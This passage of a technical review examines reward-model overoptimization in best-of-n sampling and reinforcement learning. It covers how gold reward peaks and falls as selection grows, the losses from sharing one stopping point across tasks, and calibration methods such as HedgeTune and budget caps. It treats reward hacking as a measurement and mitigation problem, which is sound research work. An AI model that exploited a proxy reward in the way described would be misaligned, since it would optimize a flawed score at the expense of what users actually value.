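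There is even less evidence on whether the peak moves between languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 20 reward models on multilingual questions about culture, but always had them choose from 16 responses, so it can't show whether quality peaks earlier in some languages. It found that reward models' scores on a benchmark about culture were a good predictor of how well they chose responses to these questions, while their scores on a general multilingual benchmark were a weak predictor.

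*Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025) reports meaningful gains from selecting outputs with readily available reward models that were not specifically multilingual. This suggests that a sampling budget above 1 is often useful outside English. No one has measured whether the best budget is the same for Indonesian as for English.

Some evidence from outside language models supports a shared budget. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), success on four simulated robot tasks generally rose with the number of candidate actions up to 32, but the gains after 8 were marginal.

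### Prompts within one task

A task's curve is an average over prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look completely different. Gao and colleagues published the responses that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy reward model had 12 million.

| n | Selected response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
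|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A remark about stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

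Proxy reward rises each time the selected response changes, while gold reward rises, falls and rises again. For this prompt, gold reward is highest at n = 30,000. But the usual answer to the riddle is a sponge, which best-of-n selected at n = 10 and later replaced, and the gold model scored the pothole higher. A stopping point chosen for this prompt from gold scores would therefore have been wrong by a factor of 3,000, because of a scoring error that would hardly matter in an average over many prompts.

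The jumps come from one series of draws, so they don't prove that this riddle has an unusual peak. Another series would have produced the sponge earlier or later, or found a different sequence of bad answers. The prompt's expected gold reward, averaged over many such series, changes smoothly with n. Averaging over prompts removes this luck, but it also removes real differences between the prompts' expected curves.

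Yano and colleagues describe how large those differences could be when answers are either right or wrong. Any of the four earlier curve shapes can occur on a single problem. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses are normally distributed, accuracy on almost every problem eventually approaches either 100% or 0%.

Suppose a policy answers every problem in a set correctly half the time. On 60% of the problems the highest-scoring responses are correct, and on the other 40% they are incorrect. As n grows, average accuracy rises from 50% toward 60%, while accuracy on the second group falls toward zero. If the two groups were the same size and their accuracy curves mirrored each other, the average would stay flat. A team would then conclude that n didn't matter, even though half of the problems would need the largest possible n and the other half would need n = 1.

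Measuring how common such splits are takes many responses per prompt. When researchers estimate best-of-n from a pool of N responses, the top-scored response gets a weight of n/N. With 32 responses, it gets half the weight at n = 16 and all of it at n = 32. On a task with right and wrong answers, the estimated curve for a single prompt therefore ends at exactly 0% or 100%, whatever the true accuracy is, unless there is a tie for first place. Averaging over hundreds of prompts largely cancels these errors, but a reliable curve for one prompt at n = 16 would need hundreds of responses to that prompt.

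The closest large-scale evidence concerns proxy scores alone. Hsu and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 AlpacaFarm prompts and estimated how the scores were distributed near the top of the reward model's range. Many responses scored close to the maximum on some prompts, but very few did on others. They cite this variation as a reason to adjust the selection rule for each prompt.

However, the shape of a score distribution doesn't show whether the highest-scored responses are good, so variety in these distributions can't by itself show how far the gold-reward peak moves from one prompt to the next. Across the 65 combinations of task and reward model, Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting where a smaller budget would help (AUC 0.355, where 0.5 is chance). They used a different measure and applied it to whole tasks, so their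 result doesn't rule out a useful signal for single prompts.

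## What is lost when one stopping point serves every task?

If gold reward peaks at different budgets for different tasks, a shared budget must miss some of the peaks. Under the equation that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, tasks that all peak late lose little by sharing a budget, but a task that peaks after a handful of draws can lose everything it gained from selection.

### The cost of missing a peak

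The best-of-n equation is R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the peak is at d* = α/(2β). Replacing α with 2βd* and completing the square gives

R(d) = βd*² − β(d − d*)².

The term βd*² is the height of the peak, so stopping at d instead of d* loses β(d − d*)². As a share of the possible gain, the loss is

(1 − d/d*)².

Stopping 30% short of d* or 30% past it loses 9% of the maximum gain. Stopping early can lose at most the whole gain, at n = 1, but the loss from stopping late has no limit. At twice d* the gain is gone, and beyond that the selected responses are worse than random ones.

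The following values come from this formula. A loss above 100% means that selection did harm.

| Peak at | Loss with n = 5 | Loss with n = 20 | Loss with n = 100 | Loss with n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5 | 0% | 35% | 124% | 290% |
| n = 20 | 14% | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| n = 100 | 28% | 6% | 0% | 8% |
| n = 1,000 | 40% | 17% | 5% | 0% |

The effect of a tenfold error in n therefore depends on where the peak is. Using 100 draws when the peak is at 1,000 loses about 5% of the gain, while using 50 when the peak is at 5 loses about 80%. The losses differ because d grows quickly over the first few draws and slowly afterward. It rises by 90% between 5 and 50 draws, but by only 28% between 100 and 1,000. If the peak is at 100 draws, any number of draws from 15 to about 1,200 keeps at least 90% of the gain, but if the peak is at 5, that range shrinks to between 3 and 9.

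### Two tasks and one budget

The earlier example had two equally common tasks, both with α = 1, whose average curve looked like a single task's. We will call them chat (β = 0.25) and code (β = 0.5). Gold reward peaks at d = 2 for chat, or about 147 draws, and at d = 1 for code, or about 6 draws. These coefficients are illustrative, and nobody has fitted the equation to either task.

| Stopping point | n | Gain on chat | Gain on code | Average gain |
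|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code's peak | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Best average | 15 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.667 |
| Smallest worst loss | 19 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.664 |
| Chat's peak | 147 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Separate stops | 147 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 |

Code loses all of its gain in gold reward when it uses chat's stopping point, while chat loses only a quarter of its gain when it uses code's. A team that has to guess a stopping point should therefore choose an early one.

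If two equally common tasks have the same α, each loses a fraction ((r − 1)/(r + 1))² of its peak gain at the best shared stopping point, where r is the ratio of their values of d*. The loss is 11% when r is 2, 25% when r is 3 and 44% when r is 5. Peaks at n = 2 and n = 32 are a factor of 3.6 apart in d, so each of those tasks would lose 32%.

### Weighting the tasks

With any number of tasks, let wᵢ be task i's share of the traffic. The average loss is the sum of wᵢβᵢ(d − dᵢ*)², which is smallest at

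d = Σ wᵢβᵢdᵢ* / Σ wᵢβᵢ.

The best single stopping point is an average of the tasks' peaks, weighted by traffic and by β. It is also the peak of the pooled curve, so a team can find it by tuning on a sample with the right mix of prompts, without fitting any coefficients. The remaining loss is the average β times the weighted variance of the peaks.

The weights include β, so tasks whose gold reward curves down sharply have more influence on the shared stopping point. In the example, code has twice the weight of chat, so the best shared d is 1.33 rather than 1.5.

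The weights also depend on the units of gold reward. Doubling every score on code leaves its peak at 6 draws but lowers the best shared budget from 15 to about 10. Unlike a separate stop for each task, a shared stop needs a common scale, so someone has to decide how much a correct program is worth compared with a better chat reply.

### Average or worst case

A small average loss can come from a severe loss on a few tasks. Gui and colleagues compared a budget of 32 draws for every combination of task and reward model with lower caps for the combinations whose top-scored responses looked bad. The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations. Essentially all of that gain came from the six coding combinations with a negative tail excess, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points.

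A team that cares about the worst-served task can minimize the largest loss instead. With two tasks, that means setting their losses equal, which gives

d = (√β₁·d₁* + √β₂·d₂*) / (√β₁ + √β₂).

For chat and code, the stopping point that minimizes the worst loss is d = 1.41, or about 19 draws, and each task loses 0.086 there. The average gain is less than 0.003 below the best average.

Maximizing the lowest gain gives a different stopping point from maximizing the average. Code gains less than chat at every budget, so the lowest gain is always code's, which peaks at 6 draws. Compared with stopping at the best average, stopping there lowers the gain on chat by 0.14 and raises the gain on code by 0.06.

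Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, study the same choice for prediction errors. They define a model's regret as its error minus the lowest achievable error. In their example, one data source always produces 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, must estimate both averages. The guess of 0.6 has a slightly lower worst squared error (0.26 against 0.29), but only because the random source is noisy whatever the guess. The guess of 0.3 has a much lower worst regret (0.03 against 0.21).

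The argument carries over to stopping points. Some tasks have low gold reward at every budget, and a rule based on the lowest level would tune the budget for them even if it hardly affected their reward. But regret isn't always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang describe a choice between two predictors. The first has an error of 0.5 on one source and 0.9 on another, and the second has errors of slightly over 0.5 and exactly 0.4 on the same sources. Minimizing the worst regret picks the first predictor to avoid a tiny extra loss on one source, but they think the second is arguably the right choice.

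### When the mix of tasks changes

The best shared stopping point changes with the mix of tasks in the prompts, even if each task's own peak stays fixed. In the two-task example, it falls from about 73 draws when code makes up 10% of prompts to 15 when code makes up half and 7 when it makes up 90%.

Suppose a team tunes the shared budget to 73 draws while code is 10% of its traffic, and code then grows to 90%. The average gain is then 0.25, and retuning would raise it to 0.53. If the team instead tunes the budget to 7 draws at 90% code, and code then falls to 10%, the average gain is 0.75, and retuning would raise it to 0.91. Growth in tasks that peak early, such as code, does more damage than a decline, so it is the more important change to watch for.

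The stop that minimizes the worst loss also limits the loss when the mix of tasks shifts. For any mix, the average loss compared with separate stops is a weighted average of the tasks' losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The loss compared with the best shared stop for that mix is smaller still. At 19 draws, neither loss can exceed 0.086.

The same sensitivity appears without a reward model. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) studied majority voting, in which a system asks a language model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. More calls help on easy questions, where the model's most likely answer is right, and hurt on hard questions, where it is wrong. As the number of calls grew, GPT-3.5's overall accuracy on high-school physics questions rose and then fell, while its accuracy kept rising on the easy questions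 and falling on the hard ones.

For questions with two possible answers, Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of model calls to combine by voting. If the model is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, the formula gives 5 calls when half the questions are easy and 17 when 90% are. When half the questions are easy, 17 calls would give 59.8% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for 5 calls and 60% for a single call. A team that tuned on mostly easy questions could therefore get slightly lower accuracy on an even mix than it would without voting.

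### The reinforcement learning version

For reinforcement learning, where R(d) = d(α − β log d) and the peak's height is βd*, the loss from stopping at d is

β[ d* − d + d log(d/d*) ].

Stopping at half of d* loses 15% of the gain, and stopping at twice d* loses 39%. These losses are smaller than those for best-of-n at the same ratio of d to d*. The best shared stopping point is a geometric average of the tasks' peaks, with the same weights wᵢβᵢ, because each task's loss has slope β log(d/d*).

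The peaks are likely to be further apart, though, because d* grows exponentially with α/β. With the coefficients used for chat and code, the reinforcement learning peaks are at 403 and 7.4 nats, and the best shared stop is at 28 nats. Stopping both tasks there loses 38% of the average gain instead of 11%. This compares only the equations, because real coefficients differ between the two methods.

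The formula also assumes that every task has the same d at a given moment. This holds in best-of-n, because the KL divergence depends only on n, apart from ties. In reinforcement learning, one training run changes the policy on all tasks, and the policy may have moved 10 nats on chat when it has moved only 2 on code. If d grows in proportion to training steps, but at a different rate cᵢ for each task, then task i peaks at step dᵢ*/cᵢ. Whether tasks can share a checkpoint then depends on this ratio and not on d* alone.

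The closest measurement of this loss comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers and there is no reward model to exploit. In *mSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained six models on a mixture of ten question-answering and reasoning datasets. One 8-billion-parameter model did best on algebra word problems after 1.25 passes through the data and on science questions after 2.75. Averaged over the six models, the best shared checkpoint scored 61.9%, while dropping each dataset from training when its accuracy peaked gave 63.7%.

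The untrained models averaged 27.1%, so the shared stop lost about 5% of the gain. That is in the low-loss range of the table above, but the difference between shared and separate stops ranged from 0.6 to 4.4 points across models. The difference also includes effects other than sharing a stop. Training continued on the remaining datasets after each one was dropped, which could make the model forget the dropped task or get better at it. Both methods also chose checkpoints using the same questions that supplied the scores, and the method with separate stops made more of these choices.

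Koh and colleagues also found that dropping the first dataset to overfit shifted the best stopping points for the remaining nine by an average of 0.91 passes. The loss formulas treat each task's best stopping point as fixed, which is reasonable for best-of-n, where the budget for one prompt doesn't affect another, but doubtful for training.

### Tasks that don't fit the equation

A single prompt can differ greatly from the averaged curve, as the sponge riddle did, so the loss formula is at most a guide for whole tasks.

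It also fails for tasks that selection harms from the second draw, such as the coding combinations whose best budget was n = 1. The equation can represent such a task only with a negative α, which puts d* below zero, where no budget can reach it. The possible gain is then zero, so a share of it is undefined, and every shared budget above 1 lowers gold reward. The same problem occurs when d* is positive but less than 0.22, because going from one draw to two takes d from 0 to 0.44, and two draws are then worse than one.

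### Pooled curves with two peaks

If every task follows the best-of-n equation, the pooled curve has only one peak. Other curves can turn twice when pooled, as in the earlier mixture of an easily exploited task and a hard problem. There the hard problem gained from every extra draw. Consider instead two equally common tasks with right and wrong answers, each with a best budget of its own:

- On the easy task, the reward model gives its top 10% of scores to polished wrong answers. The next 60% of responses are right and the rest are wrong. Accuracy is 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ.
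- On the hard task, only about 1% of responses are right. They rank above all the others except the top 0.01%, which are wrong. Accuracy is 0.9999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 30% |
| 2 | 72% | 2% | 37% |
| 8 | 43% | 8% | 25% |
| 32 | 3% | 27% | 15% |
| 128 | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| 512 | 0% | 94% | 47% |
| 4,096 | 0% | 66% | 33% |

The easy task has a single peak at n = 2 and the hard task has one at n = 463, but their average has two peaks. A team that stops when the average first falls settles on 2 draws and gets almost nothing on the hard task. A team that searches the whole range finds the higher peak, where the average is 47% but every answer on the easy task is wrong. Stopping each task at its own peak would average 83%. No shared budget is a reasonable compromise in this case, and you can't tell this from the pooled curve.

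Choi and Smith (2017) give a general condition under which a weighted sum of single-peaked curves keeps a single peak. Wherever one curve is rising and another is falling, the rising curve must flatten faster, in proportion to its slope, than the falling one. Best-of-n curves that follow the fitted equation satisfy this condition because their declines keep getting steeper. In the example, by contrast, the easy task's decline flattens as its accuracy approaches zero, while the hard task is still improving.

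Similar curves occur in ordinary neural network training. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) studied why test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. They found that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, so the total error is the sum of two U-shaped curves with minima at different times. When they adjusted the learning speeds so that the minima coincided, the second dip disappeared and the lowest achievable error fell. This suggests that aligning the tasks' gold reward peaks can work better than choosing a stopping point between them.

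Waiting a little longer before stopping may not help. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* compared stopping rules on 1,296 training runs of small networks and found that validation error almost always had several local minima. One curve had 16 before severe overfitting began. The later minima were usually only slightly better than the first, so stopping early did little harm. But in the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the later peak is 10 points higher. If the team doubled the budget at each test, accuracy would fall four times in a row, from n = 2 to n = 32, before any recovery. Even a rule that waited for three consecutive falls would stop too soon.

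When a mix of easy and hard prompts gives the calibration curve more than one peak, Gui and colleagues advise examining each group's ranking separately.

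## How can a stopping point be set for each task with gold labels?

A team that can label responses can measure the gold-reward curve of each task and stop near its peak, instead of using one compromise stopping point for all tasks. On the coding tasks where a shared budget reduced accuracy the most, budgets chosen this way recovered nearly all of the loss. But labels from people are expensive, and a measured peak applies only to the policy, reward model and kind of prompt that the team tested.

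### Calibrating on a labeled pool

For best-of-n, calibration takes five steps:

1. Collect prompts from one task and draw K responses to each, using the same policy and sampling settings as in production. K must be at least as large as the largest budget under consideration.
2. Score every response with the reward model, in the production input format.
3. Give every response a gold label from an answer checker, people or a trusted judge.
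4. Sort each prompt's responses by proxy reward and compute the expected gold reward for every n up to K, with the weights that Gao and colleagues used.
5. Average these curves over the prompts and choose the n where the average is highest.

Suppose a policy gives five answers to a question, which are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong in order of increasing proxy reward. A random answer is right 40% of the time. The higher-scored answer is right in five of the ten possible pairs, so expected accuracy at n = 2 is 50%. It falls to 40% at n = 3, 20% at n = 4 and zero at n = 5.

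One set of labels therefore covers every budget up to the size of the pool. Aouad and colleagues used the same estimator to draw whole curves from 8,192 responses per prompt. When responses tie, each gets the average gold reward of the tied group. Ties are common. In Gui and colleagues' data, the median combination of task and reward model had at least one tie on 73% of prompts.

Reinforcement learning has no such shortcut, because each checkpoint produces new responses that need new labels.

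### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm called HedgeTune that finds the peak by solving an equation. They treat n as a continuous number and look for the point where the slope of the gold-reward curve is zero. In terms of the calibration curve Q(u), the condition for best-of-n is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for responses above the quantile e^(−1/n), which is about the 90th percentile at n = 10, and negative for those below it. Increasing n moves probability from responses below this quantile to responses above it. At the peak, this shift no longer changes the average gold reward.

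HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles. It then approximates the integral by a sum over the labeled responses, finds the root with a standard method such as bisection, and rounds it to a whole number. This approach also works for other selection methods with a single setting, including one that draws a random number of responses for each prompt.

In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, Q(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best responses are at the 92nd percentile. The condition simplifies to n² = 12 × 13, which gives n ≈ 12.5, and budgets of 12 and 13 are equally good. If gold reward is scaled so that the best response gets 1, the average gold reward is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at the peak and 0.32 at n = 80.

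They also tested the method on trained reward models, using the AlpacaFarm setup of Coste and colleagues. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% label noise. Using four random seeds per condition gave 32 proxies, and each scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When gold reward rose and then fell, they could find the budget at which it peaked. When selecting by the proxy lowered gold reward from the start, the best choice was no selection.

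These experiments had about 10 million gold scores, all from a larger reward model. A team that pays people for labels will have far fewer, and its curves will be much noisier.

HedgeTune also returns a single setting for all the prompts in the calibration data. If a team gives it a mixture of chat and code, both tasks get the same stopping point, with the losses that a shared budget brings. To get a budget for each task, the team has to run HedgeTune on each one separately. The team should also compute percentiles within each prompt, because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts.

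For whole-number budgets, there is little reason to solve the equation, because a team can compute the curve for every n and take the maximum. Taking the maximum is also safer, since the slope is zero at a dip as well as at a peak. In the earlier mixture that peaked at n = 3 and dipped at n = 23, a root-finding method could return either.

### Budget caps tested on held-out prompts

The winner's curse also applies to the choice of n, because the highest point on a measured curve is partly due to luck. If several budgets are about equally good, one will look best by chance, and its measured accuracy will be too high.

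Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each task into two halves, balanced across the four policies. They chose a budget on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The default budget was 32 draws. If the tail excess of the four highest-scored responses was negative, they instead used whichever budget of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 or 32 draws did best on the half used for choosing.

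They compared these caps with soft best-of-n, which chooses among all 32 responses at random but favors those with higher proxy reward. They tuned how strongly it favors them on the same half of the labels. The gains below are in percentage points over a fixed budget of 32, with 95% intervals.

| Combinations of task and reward model | Budget caps | Soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) |
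| Six with a negative tail excess | 9.24 (5.19 to 13.83) | 9.16 (5.11 to 13.39) |

The two methods did about equally well. On the six bad combinations, all on the coding benchmark MBPP+, accuracy with 32 draws averaged 9.3 points below accuracy with the best budget, so the caps recovered almost the whole loss. Choosing caps from half the data did little harm because the best budgets were 1 or 2 and accuracy fell steeply after them. Four of the six gains remained significant after a correction for testing many combinations, but the other two, of 3.9 and 4.5 points, did not.

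For four of the six reward models, the best budget was 1, so the cap turned selection off. A team in this position might do better with another reward model for code, because a good one could raise accuracy above that of a random response.

The rule for lowering the budget is also quite conservative, because it applies only if the top eighth of responses is worse than average. Gold reward can peak and fall well before that happens. In the earlier example with a worthless top 1%, gold reward falls from 0.81 at n = 9 to 0.70 at n = 32, but the top eighth is still much better than average, so the rule would leave the budget at 32. To detect such losses, a team has to test the gold reward curve itself, with enough prompts to distinguish a real decline from noise.

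### Which tasks need a cap?

Labeling a full pool for every task is wasteful if most tasks don't need a cap. Gui and colleagues therefore tested how well three measurements on the choosing half predicted a reliable gain on the other half. The two halves of each of the 65 combinations gave 130 cases, nine of which had a reliable gain.

| Predictor | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
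|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 (0.449 to 0.973) |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 (0.337 to 0.953) |
| Spread of the top proxy scores | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.117) |

The AUC is the chance that a case with a gain ranks above a case without one. Average precision measures how many of the highest-ranked cases gain, and random guessing would score about 0.07. Rank accuracy is the share of right–wrong pairs that the reward model orders correctly. Tail excess and rank accuracy were both good predictors, and the difference between them was within the range of chance. The spread of the top scores, the only one of the three that needs no gold labels, was useless as a predictor.

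This suggests that a team could first measure ordinary accuracy on a few hundred right–wrong pairs from each task, then label full pools only for tasks where it is near or below 50%. In these data, that check would have found the six bad combinations. It would miss a reward model that ranks most responses well but fails at the very top of its ranking, as in the simulation where gold reward declined despite a rank accuracy of 82.8%.

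The evidence is also narrow, since eight of the nine gains came from MBPP+ and the other from the science benchmark GPQA. Either predictor could do worse on other kinds of failures.

### How many labels does a task need?

A pool of 500 prompts with 32 responses each needs 16,000 labels. For code with unit tests or mathematics with known answers, labeling requires only compute. If people judge the responses at one minute each, labeling takes about 270 hours for a single task.

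Even then, small losses are hard to detect. With about 500 prompts, the 95% intervals for the six gains on MBPP+ extended roughly 4 points either way. Narrowing them to 1 point either way would take about 8,000 prompts, 16 times as many. Drawing more responses to the same prompts would help less, because different prompts have different curves. And at n = 32, a pool of 32 responses supplies only one winner per prompt.

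*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* appears to recommend the opposite. It found that, with a fixed budget, more responses per prompt helped more than additional prompts. But that result concerns measuring a reward model's error, not comparing budgets close to the size of the pool.

If labels cost much more than responses, a team can skip most of the labels. Suppose it draws 32 responses to a prompt in sequence. The best-of-n choice changes only when a new response has a higher proxy reward than all the earlier ones, which happens on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32 = 4.1 times, counting the first response. Labeling only those responses gives an unbiased estimate of the gold reward at every n up to 32. The 16,000 labels would then cover almost 4,000 prompts instead of 500. The estimate for each prompt is noisier at small n than with a fully labeled pool, but exactly as precise at n = 32.

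The team also needs to estimate how uncertain the chosen budget is, which it can do by bootstrapping: repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement and recomputing the curve. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) uses this method for image generation, to put an interval on the number of draws at which best-of-n matches a model trained with reinforcement learning. The same method can put an interval on the budget at which the curve peaks.

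A small group of prompts can easily appear to need its own cap. In that study, accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at n = 32, but accuracy on prompts about new objects peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at n = 32. This drop is weak evidence for a separate cap, because 0.6 points would be fewer than three images even over all 398 prompts.

A wide interval around the peak doesn't matter much if the curve is flat there. An interval for the loss at the team's planned budget is more useful.

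Another way to save labels is to share information between tasks, for example by moving a noisy estimate for one task toward the average of the others. This works well if the tasks are similar, but it can hide the exceptions that calibration is supposed to find. In Gui and colleagues' data, 59 of the 65 combinations had no sign of a bad tail, and averaging over them would have pulled the budgets for the other six toward 32.

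### When the policy, reward model or prompts change

Khalaf and colleagues describe their method as "one-time calibration", but the calibration remains valid only while the policy, reward model and prompts stay about the same. As the coding results showed, a budget that does little harm with one policy can do much more harm with another.

A team that changes its reward model can reuse its gold labels, because the labels belong to the responses. It only has to score the old pool with the new reward model and recompute every curve. Gui and colleagues evaluated 13 reward models this way with one set of labels. A new policy produces different responses, which need new labels. A team that updates its policy every month would have to repeat the labeling each time, or at least check the highest-scored responses on tasks with a large budget.

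Separate budgets also require the system to identify the task of each incoming prompt. In the previous section's illustrative example of chat and code tasks, separate stops at 147 and 6 draws gave an average gain of 0.750, compared with 0.667 for the best shared budget. If a classifier mislabels 10% of the prompts of each kind, the gain from separate stops falls to 0.713. If it mislabels more than 22%, separate budgets do worse than a shared one.

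Mistaking a code prompt for chat does more harm than the reverse, because code loses more at chat's budget than chat does at code's. If the classifier can only choose between the two budgets, it should choose code's smaller budget whenever the chance that a prompt is code exceeds one third. It can do slightly better by using the best shared budget for a mixture in which code's share equals that chance.

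### When the gold label comes from another judge

For tasks without an answer checker, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, or a reward model too expensive to run in production. Such a judge can make mistakes without moving the measured peak. If it accepts 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones at every budget, the measured curve is a flatter version of the true one and peaks at the same budget.

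The peak moves if the judge's errors change as n increases. Suppose true accuracy falls from 70% at n = 8 to 60% at n = 64, and the judge accepts every correct response. If it also accepts 10% of the incorrect responses selected at n = 8 but 40% of those selected at n = 64, measured accuracy rises from 73% to 76%. The team would then choose n = 64, even though its responses are worse. This could easily happen if the judge and the reward model both favor long or polished answers, because selection makes such answers more common.

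A few human labels can reveal this problem if they cover responses selected at different budgets. One way to use them is prediction-powered inference, which averages the judge's scores over all responses, then adds the average of human label minus judge score on a random labeled sample. This gives an unbiased estimate of the average human label even if the judge is biased.

How many labels this saves depends on how often the judge is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives θ(1 − θ)/τ² as the number of labels needed to estimate an accuracy θ with a standard error of τ from human labels alone. For an accuracy of 70% and a standard error of 1 percentage point, that is 2,100 labels. If the judge is wrong on 5% of responses and the pool of judged responses is large, the correction needs at most about 500. If the judge is wrong on 20%, it can need 2,000, which saves almost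 nothing. The paper derives a similar comparison for a different correction and describes its result as an idealized criterion, not a realized saving.

Two other studies examine how best to use a small set of labels. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) takes a predictor from one setting and corrects it for another. Its experiments on census data, bicycle rentals and speech recognition used between 50 and 2,000 gold labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that, with a panel of imperfect judges, using the labels to correct every judge's scores is usually better than using them to pick the most accurate judges. Neither result comes from tests of best-of-n budgets, where the judge must stay reliable on responses that another model has selected for high scores.

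### Can reward-model benchmarks replace labels?

Public benchmarks already measure the accuracy of reward models on many tasks, so a team might hope to use them to set its budget. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested how well benchmark scores predict overoptimization. They measured overoptimization as the area between the fitted gold and proxy curves, divided by the area under the gold curve. For each of 14 reward models, this took 1,024 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems, or more than 500,000 responses. They then looked for a less demanding test that would give similar results.

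Depending on which of 16 designs the test used, its scores explained between about 1% and 94% of the variation in overoptimization (r² of 0.01 to 0.94). The worst designs paired human-written correct solutions with incorrect ones from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written versions, so a reward model could often separate correct from incorrect solutions without evaluating the mathematics. The best design used three correct and three incorrect solutions from various models and counted a success only if every correct solution scored higher than every incorrect one.

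Benchmarks that agreed more closely with the overoptimization measure weren't always more useful. One design had an r² of almost 0.9 for overoptimization but 0.74 for results after PPO training, while another had an r² of more than 0.83 for those results. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using overoptimization to check a benchmark, not as the target for designing one.

Kim and colleagues also tried their approach on code and safety with nine reward models. It predicted best-of-16 results on code better than two existing benchmarks did. On safety, where a language model judge supplied the gold labels, the ranking was still informative, but r² was not significant. They attribute this to the judge's unstable verdicts.

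Later benchmarks vary in how well they predict results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with best-of-16 performance for 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87. The mathematics part predicted performance in mathematics and code well, but the correlation was lower for precise instruction following. For PPO, some top-scoring reward models did badly when their base model differed from the policy's. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' preferences, the best of three benchmarks had a Spearman rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results.

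A benchmark's metric can matter as much as its choice of tasks. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts. Verdict accuracy only weakly predicted results after training, but a score that also checked the explanations had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and that accuracy alone may not capture overoptimization.

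Even a perfect correlation would not give a team its stopping point, because these benchmarks rank reward models, and setting a stopping point requires comparing budgets for a single reward model. A correlation at n = 16 can help a team choose which reward model to use at 16 draws, but it doesn't show whether 8 or 32 draws would be better. The overoptimization measure of Kim and colleagues has the same limitation, because it reduces a curve to one number, and curves with different peaks can have the same value.

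Frick and colleagues published the labeled responses behind their benchmark. These can be more useful than the benchmark's scores, because a team could run its own reward model on them and find out whether the model does badly on code. To set a budget, the team would still need labeled responses from its own policy.

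## Can the amount of selection be set for each prompt without gold labels?

A team can use gold labels to set a selection budget for each task, but prompts within a task can still need different amounts of selection. The team can't label hundreds of responses to every incoming prompt, so a per-prompt rule has to use what the system already has, such as the proxy scores, the policy's probabilities and the reward model's internal activations. Several such rules reduce overoptimization, but each has a strength setting whose best value depends on how reliable the reward model is. No one has shown that any of these rules finds the gold-reward peak of a single prompt.

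### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and returns response i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/T), where rᵢ is its proxy reward and T is a temperature. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 2. At T = 1, their chances of being returned are 9%, 24% and 67%. At T = 1/3, the top response's chance rises to 95%. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a nearly uniform random choice.

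Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made proxy reward equal to gold reward except among the top-scored responses, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5%, soft best-of-n at its best temperature gave about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

Finding the best temperature takes gold labels. At that temperature, gold reward and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the responses the rule returns, so favoring high scores slightly more or less gains nothing. Proxy scores alone aren't enough to compute this correlation.

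Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has a single setting, μ. For each prompt, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. This is meant to imitate the policy that gets the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence, which takes too much compute to sample from directly. If proxy scores follow a uniform distribution, Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than that policy to reach the same proxy reward.

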